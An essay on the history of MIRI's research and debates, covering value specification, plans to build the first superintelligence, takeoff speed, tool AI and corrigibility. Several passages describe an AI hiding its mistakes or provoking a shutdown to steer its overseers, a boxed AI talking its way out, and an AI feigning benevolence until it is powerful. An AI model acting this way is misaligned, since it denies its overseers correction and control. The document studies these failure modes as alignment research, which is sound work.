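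### The AI that wanted smiles

Yudkowsky gave such an argument during a several-year dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed building machines that love people. Engineers would train a simple machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what it had learned into more intelligent machines as their goal.

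When the two argued about this in May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine just as well. In a 2006 draft book chapter, he replaced the mannequins with microscopic smiley faces filling the galaxy.

His fullest explanation, from June 2006, uses an imaginary set of training examples. Three smiles are labeled "good", and twelve other things (dogs, cats, boats and a car) are labeled "bad". The rules "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen examples. The engineers meant the first, but nothing in the examples excludes the second.

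While the machine is weak, both rules lead it to please people, because that is the only way it can get smiles. Once it can build things out of molecules, the two rules lead to very different worlds. If a tiny face takes a million atoms, the atoms in one human body would make about 7 × 10²¹ faces, so a machine following the looser rule would get far more smiles by turning a person into tiny faces than by making that person smile.

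Hibbard (2006) replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. Hibbard (2003) had argued more fully that intelligence works by building a model of the world, and that a good model would connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that a baby loves its mother for warmth and milk, and later for much else. He also wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

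Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a person and still count both as smiles, because being able to distinguish two things does not mean classifying them as the engineers would like. Understanding what the engineers had meant would not help, because the machine would act on the rule it had learned, which did not include their intentions. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky had added that the AI does not inspect its code and return it if it is faulty, since the AI is the code. By the time it could fill the galaxy with smiley faces, it would be too late for anyone to correct it by showing disapproval.

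Hibbard asked whether this was supposed to be a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. Yudkowsky said friendliness, and he had the stronger argument on this point. Hibbard's own *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) describes reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means. If the two are separate, improving the means will not fix a bad motive. Hibbard would refuse to swap his wife for a recording of her voice because he cares about her, and her voice matters to him as a sign of how she is.

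Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had picked an easy target, and here he had a point. Hibbard had already revised his proposal so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then build tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny faces. Hibbard asked him to consider an even stronger machine that recognised people as accurately as any human and modelled what made each of them happy in the long term. It would also count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no incentive to kill miserable people. Yudkowsky dismissed this as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

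The fifteen examples show that a machine could learn the wrong rule, but not that it would. Whether it would depends on how learning systems generalise, which researchers can now study in real systems. In 2006 neither man could test a system that knew much about people.

Hibbard eventually gave up his proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the AI would get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but called it moot. His own example may be better, because it doesn't require the machine to mistake anything for a person, and the machine can have exactly the goal its makers intended. The plan fails because people care about more than being satisfied, which is the premise about complexity.

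### Coherent extrapolated volition

If any list of values leaves something out, programmers need some other way to give an AI its goal. In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed having the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

He explained "volition" with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

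The AI would do this for everyone. It would model how people would think if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where the results agreed. In judging agreement, it might give a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity more weight than a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thought the AI should not start filling people's lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

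Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate how people's values would develop because he did not trust the morals of 2004. Within living memory, black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus. He thought that people a few years on might be equally appalled by something that seemed normal in 2004, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school. An AI with fixed values would preserve such mistakes forever. It would also give its programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks", more say over the future than anyone else. Under his scheme, the AI would change the rules now if it predicted that people would later be horrified by them.

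In the same essay, he warned against treating this as a plan. He divided the work into keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and designing a framework for the goal that does not wipe out humanity. He called the framework the hard part, and extrapolated volition helps only with choosing the goal. An AI that fills the world with smiley faces when its makers ask for happiness would do no better if they asked it for humanity's volition. He compared arguing about which goal to choose to planning the victory party before winning the revolution.

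He also declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He had confused a starting procedure for finding out what people want, which may then replace itself, with a description of a nice place to live. The rules about how much agreement an action needs were mostly part of the description, and building them in from the start might make it too hard for people to change the system later. He left the confusion in the published text and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

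Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that there would be a single collective volition to compute, because a prediction of how people will develop gives a range of possible futures, and perhaps no one volition holds across all of them. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in his plan. If the extrapolation was too chaotic, the young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

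Hibbard replied that this would not stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method, and that the essay advised its readers to ignore the politics of AI. He inferred that the institute would have to build one before every other group, though the essay did not say so. He found it hard to imagine the institute beating competitors that included Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense.

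## Why did the institute still mean to build the first superintelligence itself?

Hibbard had inferred the plan correctly. In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He said that someone had to do it and that "'Someone' is us". Commenters on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) quote the video. Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, suggested in 2004 that the institute might do more good by warning people about unsafe AI.

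Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually spoke of the institute, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser hoped this would never be necessary, and the words "as necessary" in that year's mission statement were a compromise between the two men. One commenter doubts that building superintelligence was ever the institute's main plan, because the MIRI researchers he knew were mostly trying to make progress on alignment and build up a field, but his memories go back only about a decade, to well after the video.

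### Why the danger seemed a reason to build

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky compared ways to prevent a misaligned superintelligence from killing everyone by how many people would have to cooperate in each. This comparison led him away from the obvious response of not building a superintelligence.

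Yudkowsky distinguished plans by how much cooperation they need. Some fail if a single group refuses to go along, and he called these unworkable. Halting a technology is usually a plan of this kind. Other plans need a majority of voters, legislators or countries, and he thought these sometimes succeed, but only after decades of work by many people. A local plan needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place. He considered it "vastly easier" to raise $100 million than to change politics worldwide.

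Which plan can work depends on what a single AI can do. If the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe alone, it would be enough for most researchers to cooperate, since most do not want to build a dangerous AI and laws could punish the careless. But perhaps any one AI could destroy humanity, while no benevolent AI could stop people from building more. Yudkowsky compared that situation to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs comes up. If each new project had a 2% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving fifty projects would be about 36%.

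He expected neither of these. He thought the first AI to pass some threshold would probably be able to wipe out humanity if its goal was wrong, and to prevent any later hostile AI if its goal was right. In one of his examples, an AI works out protein folding three days before its rival, gets nanotechnology six hours before the rival does, and uses those six hours to disable the rival project. He concluded that "the first AI must be Friendly". Only one team would have to make a Friendly AI, but it would have to succeed at the first attempt and before anyone less careful reached the threshold.

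This reasoning can favour building even when the odds are poor. Suppose a careful team has a 20% chance of finishing first and a 50% chance of getting the goal right. Its plan then has a 10% chance of working. That makes building a much better choice than campaigning for a ban if the ban has a 1% chance of holding, but a much worse one if the ban has a 30% chance. The case for building therefore depended as much on pessimism about bans as on fear of AI.

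Yudkowsky was pessimistic mostly because of hardware. Inspectors could watch for plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw materials of AI were already in wristwatches and dishwashers, and "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He would not argue for limits on supercomputers, but he would not bother to fight them either, because he did not expect the good side to need such machines.

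He granted that regulators might control a small number of extremely expensive computers. That exception now looks more important than he thought, because the leading AI systems come from data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. He was right that any given level of computing power gets cheaper, so such controls would have to tighten over time.

### How a small team was supposed to win

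The institute hoped to understand intelligence better than its competitors did, and did not expect to outspend them. In its 2010 paper on catastrophic risks, the Singularity Institute suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and a small group can have such an insight. Yudkowsky's chapter describes hardware as a substitute for understanding, because people with faster computers need to know less to build an AI. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error without any understanding.

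The chapter also describes how the plan could fail. Neural networks are opaque, and the people who developed them had not been thinking about Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was a world full of powerful, publicly available AI techniques that could produce an unfriendly AI, but could not produce a Friendly one without redoing decades of work. That is roughly what happened. People still understand little of how today's neural networks work inside, and builders with a lot of hardware made powerful AI before anyone had the insight.

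Two remarks in the 2010 paper are hard to reconcile with trying to win a race to superintelligence. The institute called itself "too small to carry out all the needed research", and it warned that the winner of an arms race might be "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". A careful team would not make that trade, so it would need a long lead to win.

### Could one project outrun the world?

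Yudkowsky expected the AI itself to create the lead. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The physicists added layers slowly and steadily. When they withdrew the last control rod with the 57th layer in place, k reached 1.0006 and the radiation began doubling every two minutes.

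An AI's self-improvements could multiply the way neutrons do. If each improvement led to 0.9994 others on average, the first would set off a total of about 1,700 before the process stopped, but at 1.0006 the process would keep growing. So slow progress in AI research would not show how fast an AI could improve once each improvement led to more than one other on average.

Yudkowsky's real-life example was human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and natural selection had acted on them more or less steadily for millions of years. Yet people "went from caves to skyscrapers" in a few tens of thousands of years.

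The reactor shows that a process can have such a threshold, but not that AI research has one. Fermi's k also stayed roughly constant while the reaction grew, whereas engineers tend to find the easiest improvements to a program first. Bayesian Investor's review *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) found some of the chapter's claims about speed implausible, but pointed out that the argument requires only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on speed.

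Robin Hanson doubted that advantage. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008, and the institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson thought machine intelligence might make the world economy double in weeks rather than years, but he doubted that one project could keep the gains to itself.

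Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps the best ones private, uses them to build better ones, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools often improve one another, he wrote, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

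Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team presented the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. If a head start in such tools could let a small group get far ahead of everyone else, this group had an excellent chance. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

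He also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological competition gets ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if the first competitor to arrive can easily seize a valuable resource. It narrows if information leaks, or if competitors share standards and need one another's products. Early life on Earth seems to have had a single winner that eliminated every other form. The results of farming and industry were much less lopsided, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

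Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added some conditions of his own. The most important was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output goes back into improving the competitor. Engelbart's tools helped his team work but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the designer. Yudkowsky thought this largely explained why Engelbart had not taken over the world, as human brains had.

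### What AI progress since 2008 shows

Hanson has been mostly right about who gets ahead. Several American and Chinese companies have powerful systems, and when one finds a better method, others usually catch up within months. They hire one another's staff, read many of the same papers and depend on a few makers of advanced chips. Their systems improved over years, through many small advances and vastly more computing power.

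Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on how AI would work. Hanson had hopes for Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand, but general learning methods did far better. Yudkowsky had also imagined an impressive prototype that attracted enough money to buy a thousand times more computing power. Something like that has happened, though the money went to several companies rather than one.

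The debate is still unsettled, because AI has only recently begun to play a significant part in improving AI. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. Several companies have this feedback loop, which is not what Yudkowsky described, but if the loop is fast enough, a company that is a few weeks ahead could still gain a decisive lead.

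A critic in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* says Yudkowsky's scenario would require software that is many orders of magnitude better on existing hardware, vastly better chips from existing factories, or a new way of making chips. Only the software route avoids a wait for new chips. Commenters on MIRI's *The Problem* still disagree about whether three years of working with near-human AIs would change its conclusion.

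Yudkowsky had allowed that he might be wrong about how fast AI would advance. He wrote in 2008 that if no sudden jump came, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly. Preparing for the worst case would still have been useful, much as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars.

### Finding the people

The institute's plan relied on insight, so it needed people who might have it. In April 2003, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The subject suited the job. Yudkowsky had taken years to catch his own bad reasoning, but a team with only one attempt could not learn from a failed launch, so its members would have to catch theirs early.

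Yudkowsky's book became hundreds of essays, which he first published on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 he used them to launch his own site, LessWrong. That year the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", and many participants in its Visiting Fellows programme had discovered the institute there. In 2010 Yudkowsky also began a long work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Several of the institute's larger donors first discovered the institute through it.

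The Singularity Summit ran every year from 2006 to 2012, starting at Stanford University. It brought publicity and contacts, including with people who went on to build AI companies, but it did not help to design a Friendly AI. When the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, one observer, Joshua Fox, praised the sale and called the event "always off-topic". The institute's rationality training had by then become a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. This work had brought the institute readers, donors and some future researchers, but the institute still had no design for a Friendly AI that anyone could start building.

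For a while the institute had supported a researcher who was writing AI code. Ben Goertzel, whose company was called Novamente, became the institute's director of research in 2007. OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, started in 2008 with a grant from the institute and a donation of Novamente's software. Google funded eleven interns to work on it that summer.

OpenCog is hard to reconcile with the plan to build a Friendly AI first. It was open source, so anyone could use it, including the careless builders the institute wanted to beat, and nobody had shown that it would be Friendly. The institute put less emphasis on the project after Emerson left in 2009, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

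### Goertzel's objection

In October 2010 Goertzel published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The idea was that anyone who built an advanced AI without first making sure it was Friendly would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel could not find a careful argument for this in one place, so he pieced one together from conversations and scattered writings.

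He mainly argued that engineers would not pick an AI's mind at random, and he saw no strong reason to expect roughly human values to turn into something lethal. He also doubted that theory alone would solve the problem. He wanted researchers to build simple general AIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment, after which humanity could decide on the next steps together.

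One of the institute's answers was that human values are complex, so a rough copy of them may leave out a part that matters. Another, from its 2010 paper, was that an unsafe AI might "actively mimic safe benevolence" until it became powerful, because people would destroy it if they knew its goals. Its good behaviour in experiments would therefore be weak evidence that it was safe.

This is a serious problem for experiments on an AI clever enough to deceive its testers, but Goertzel's toddler AIs would not be that clever. How much researchers could learn from them depends on how long they would take to become dangerous, so this dispute, like the one with Hanson, is partly about how quickly AI would improve.

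AI companies have followed much of Goertzel's advice. They build systems, study their behavior and use what they learn to build the next ones. But the companies are competing with one another, and they have not waited for humanity to decide on each step.

### Could a team know that its AI was safe?

Even a team that built a superintelligence first would have to decide whether to switch it on. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence, had a formal argument that it was Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched it on.

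He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He quoted Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers often prove a system secure and later discover a mistake in the proof or in its definition of "secure". Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90% figure. But the careful team in the earlier example had only a one-in-five chance of finishing first, so if he was right, it would succeed less than one time in fifty. Campaigning for a ban would then be the better choice even if the ban had only a 2% chance of holding.

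Karnofsky also thought the institute resembled an ineffective organisation, and that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding their money. Muehlhauser read a draft and said the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered by the institute in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour. He was considering the institute for GiveWell Labs, a project that later became Open Philanthropy, one of the institute's largest donors.

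In 2025 Wei Dai argued that the institute's plan to build the first superintelligence would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because it relied on the institute's own untested theory of what is good and would have given a small group power over the world without its consent. A small team could also never be sure it had found every hidden flaw, so it would either be cautious enough never to launch its AI, which would make the plan pointless, or launch anyway, which would be reckless. "Pointless" is too harsh, since a team that never launched could still have published useful research, but that would not have stopped a careless builder from creating superintelligence first.

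Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that listing a plan's faults is not enough when every alternative may be worse. He expects someone to build superintelligence eventually, and thinks even a large international project would have nearly all the faults on Dai's list. Dai preferred to delay AI while people found ways to make humans more intelligent. Byrnes answered that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI research along with everything else.

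### AI as a tool

Karnofsky also proposed building AI as a tool rather than an agent, so that everything would not depend on making a Friendly AI. An agent, as he used the word, works out which action would most increase some quantity, and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver.

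Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from action in nearly all software, and that a very intelligent tool could help people solve alignment. He complained that the institute had ignored this possibility. When it discussed an AI that only answers questions, it pictured an agent trapped in a box. Yudkowsky had good reason to doubt that a box would contain an AI, because he had played a boxed AI in conversations with volunteers, and the first three, in 2002 and 2005, all let him out.

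Yudkowsky replied that summer that a tool would leave most of the problem unsolved. He argued that Google Maps is safe because people know what they want from a route and can see whether they are getting it. A tool that planned something far more complicated would have to account for which outcomes people consider good, and people might not be able to check its plan. If they carried out a plan they did not understand, they would be little safer than if the machine had acted on its own.

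Early chatbots looked a lot like Karnofsky's tools, since they answered a question and waited for the next. Then companies let the same models run programs, browse the web and work for hours on a task, and these agents are now their main product. Karnofsky was right that the tool and agent modes can be separated, since a user can often choose whether a system proposes a change or makes it.

Karnofsky had answered the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals by saying that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too. But ordinary customers also choose agents, because approving every step takes up the time they wanted to save. Karnofsky had even suggested letting a tool skip human review of some requests for data once experience showed that this worked.

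Today's systems are also much less transparent than he hoped. Google Maps, as he described it, scores routes by factors such as distance and traffic. A large neural network has no such list of options and scores for people to read. Its explanation of a choice may not be the real reason for it, so a person can approve its plan without knowing why it chose that plan.

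## What did its mathematical research try to do, and what did it produce?

In Karnofsky's thought experiment, 100 experts check a formal argument that a superintelligence is Friendly. In 2013 nobody could have written such an argument, or said exactly what it should prove. From 2013 to 2018 the institute mostly tried to solve the second problem.

### From outreach to mathematics

When MIRI (2013) explained its change of direction that April, it doubted that more publicity would achieve much. Two university groups with more prestige, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were taking up that work. MIRI also limited strategic research, the study of how AI might develop and what anyone could do about it, to a minority of its research budget, because very few people could contribute and academics took little notice of it. A mathematician,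 by contrast, can quickly understand a clearly stated problem and may enjoy it without worrying about superintelligence. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on one draft within hours of its being posted on MIRI's blog.

Some questions about Friendly AI, such as how to extrapolate human values, were too confusing to state as mathematics. The institute hoped to formalize them eventually, and meanwhile worked on problems it could already state mathematically. Those problems were easier to start on, but that didn't mean they were the most important.

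Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky gave further reasons at a meeting in October 2013, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) transcribes. Muehlhauser expected mathematics to attract cleverer people, who might then think about strategy too. Yudkowsky said civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so the institute would have to.

The institute began with workshops, most of them a week long, which it expected to cost about $5,000 each. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended five workshops that year. Fifteen had a PhD and three held a faculty post. Muehlhauser judged that the institute had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined, but those years had produced only a few essays and three "somewhat technical" papers. The leading researchers he approached complained most often that the work was not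 formal or clear enough. At the end of the year the institute had only one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky, and four people running operations. It expected to hire two of the workshop participants. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) promised less outreach and more technical research.

### Theory before engineering

The institute used the name "agent foundations" for its mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and modify itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that engineers cannot justify confidence in a reasoner until they can say what good reasoning is.

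Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas a position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that looks through the whole tree of possible moves and replies and works backwards from the end. No computer can search the full tree, but programmers need the description to know what their shortcuts are meant to approximate, and without it they would find it hard to justify trusting a shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for intelligence in general.

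MIRI's researchers did not think testing could replace mathematical theory. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary program was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed its test but would have failed away from those computers. A superintelligence could find far stranger solutions, and people might not survive the first one that went wrong.

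The agenda lists four problems in designing a reliable agent:

- how it should learn about a world that contains it
- how it should choose between actions
- how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to check
- how it should reason about a successor more intelligent than itself

The agenda also covers agents that tolerate their makers' mistakes and agents that learn what to value. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to solve and that people could not safely leave to an AI. For instance, an AI with a reason to deceive its makers would be a poor choice to research how to prevent deception. A paper on successors followed in January 2015, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). In 2016 the institute added a second agenda, on machine learning.

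### Why an agent cannot prove its successor safe

The institute expected a seed AI to rewrite itself many times, so the AI's safety would depend on how well it judged each new version. A cautious AI might require a proof that each new version was safe. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this, arising from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any sentence in its language. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P. One would expect a sound system to be able to prove the first statement for every P, since it only says that T's proofs can be relied on. In fact T can prove it only for sentences that T can prove anyway. The proof takes four steps:

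1. T's language contains a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P".
2. Suppose T proves L. A computer can check that proof, so T also proves that it proves L. Combining this with L gives P. T can formalise this whole argument, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Joining this to step 2 gives "if T proves L, then P". That sentence is L, so T has proved L.
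4. T therefore also proves that it proves L, and step 3 then gives P.

Suppose program A runs a dam and opens a gate only after proving in T that doing so will not flood the valley. A could hand the dam to B, a faster program that follows the same rule and also uses T. From B's code, A can prove that B will open a gate only if T proves that doing so is safe. To approve B, A must get from "T proves it is safe" to "it is safe". By Löb's theorem, A can take that step only where T already proves that opening the gate is safe, so A would have to find a proof for every gate B might open. If A could do that, it would have little need for B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave the name "Vingean principle", after Vernor Vinge, to the idea that an agent that can work out everything its successor will do does not have a more intelligent successor.

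A could use a stronger system, T plus the assumption that T's proofs are correct. It could then approve B, but B could approve only a successor with a system weaker than T. Each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but one of these methods left the agent believing that standard set theory contains a contradiction. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) considered letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

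The obstacle is real for agents that demand proof, but people rely on colleagues and on their own future judgement without proof. Soares and Fallenstein replied that many of the same difficulties reappear in early probabilistic logics, and that an AI might seek something close to proof before making a change it could not undo. These points are a reason to study the problem, but they do not show that every self-improving AI will face it.

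### A button the agent should neither press nor protect

If nobody can prove an AI safe in advance, its makers will want to be able to correct it later. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. A corrigible AI must let its makers change it or switch it off, must not deceive them, must repair or at least report broken safety measures, and must build only successors that are also corrigible.

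If programmers penalise deception, an agent that gains by misleading them will look for ways to do so that their definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to search for such ways, because they thought it unwise to run that search even if it seemed certain to fail.

They studied a simple case, in which an agent acts, its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers supply two utility functions. N scores how well the agent does its normal work, and S rewards shutting down. The simplest combination is:

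- U = N if nobody presses the button
- U = S if somebody presses it

The difficulty lies in how large the reward for shutting down should be. Suppose that normal work is worth 100 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can hide its mistakes, which cuts the chance to 10%, or misbehave on purpose, which raises it to 90%. Either trick makes its normal work worth 99 instead of 100. Its expected utility is then:

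| Reward for shutting down | Behave normally | Hide mistakes | Misbehave on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 90.1 | 18.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 150 | 109.1 | 189.9 |

If the reward is low, the agent tries to keep the button from being pressed, and if it is high, the agent provokes its programmers into pressing it. Soares and colleagues proved that both results hold in general. A reward of 100 works here, but only while normal work is also worth 100. A lottery win would give the agent a reason to keep the button from being pressed, and a loss would give it a reason to get somebody to press it.

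They therefore adapted an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined an AI with explosives attached and a guard holding the detonator, and asked how to make the AI indifferent to the explosion. In the 2015 version, U is still N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, U is S + f(a), where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

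E is the expected value. The first term is the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore E[N | no press, a] whether or not somebody presses the button, so it will not give up any utility merely to change the chance of a press. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent can no longer affect f(a), so it maximises S and shuts down.

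The correction still fails in two ways. First, it gives an agent that builds new systems or rewrites itself no reason to keep the shutdown working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take an extra minute. The agent will not do it, because f(a) offsets any low score S gives to a shutdown that leaves the machines running.

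It would also, in effect, plan as though nobody would ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility becomes 10. An agent that could not reach the button might instead try to make the programmers press it by threatening to do damage whenever the agent was unlucky.

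Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about fixing the machinery problem, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. S is also hard to write, since it is unclear whether a robot builder should drop everything at once or spend several days making the site safe. They left the overall problem "wide open".

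*A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility, without unusual assumptions about agents. They therefore apply less to systems that do not maximise a fixed utility function, and nobody has shown that today's language models maximise one.

### Beliefs as market prices

Even an agent that reasons in probabilities has difficulty with mathematics, because probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about something the agent knows how to calculate but has not calculated yet. Suppose it is true that a very distant digit of π is a 7. Then every other true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

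*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated such a reasoner's beliefs as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 30% probability. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow process outputs more and more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

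Suppose that each day n, the reasoner prices the statement "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 90 cents. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share a day will pay out 10 cents on average and make an average of 80 cents a day indefinitely. If the price stayed at 2 cents, a trader could make an average of 8 cents a day by buying. So the price has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, in which case the prices must come to reflect those predictions.

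Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It gathers all efficient traders into one firm, limits what each can lose, and chooses each day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing. They showed that the criterion implies many properties that others had wanted separately. The prices become logically consistent in the limit, and the reasoner learns many patterns long before it can prove them. The reasoner does not stay certain of a claim that nobody can prove. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones and to describe its own beliefs accurately, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

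This is progress on self-trust, because the reasoner relies on its later self without a proof that its later self is right. But the later self is the same algorithm after running for longer, while a self-improving AI has to judge a new design.

The criterion also does not determine what anyone should believe today. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, had no proof when the paper appeared. A logical inductor could assign it almost any probability for the first million days, because changing the probabilities on finitely many days does not stop it from being a logical inductor. The algorithm also uses computing power very inefficiently and makes no decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

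### Copies, and agents inside the world

The institute also studied how an agent should make decisions. Suppose two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Neither program can influence the other, and each scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so by standard causal reasoning both should defect. But because the programs are identical, they always make the same choice, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each.

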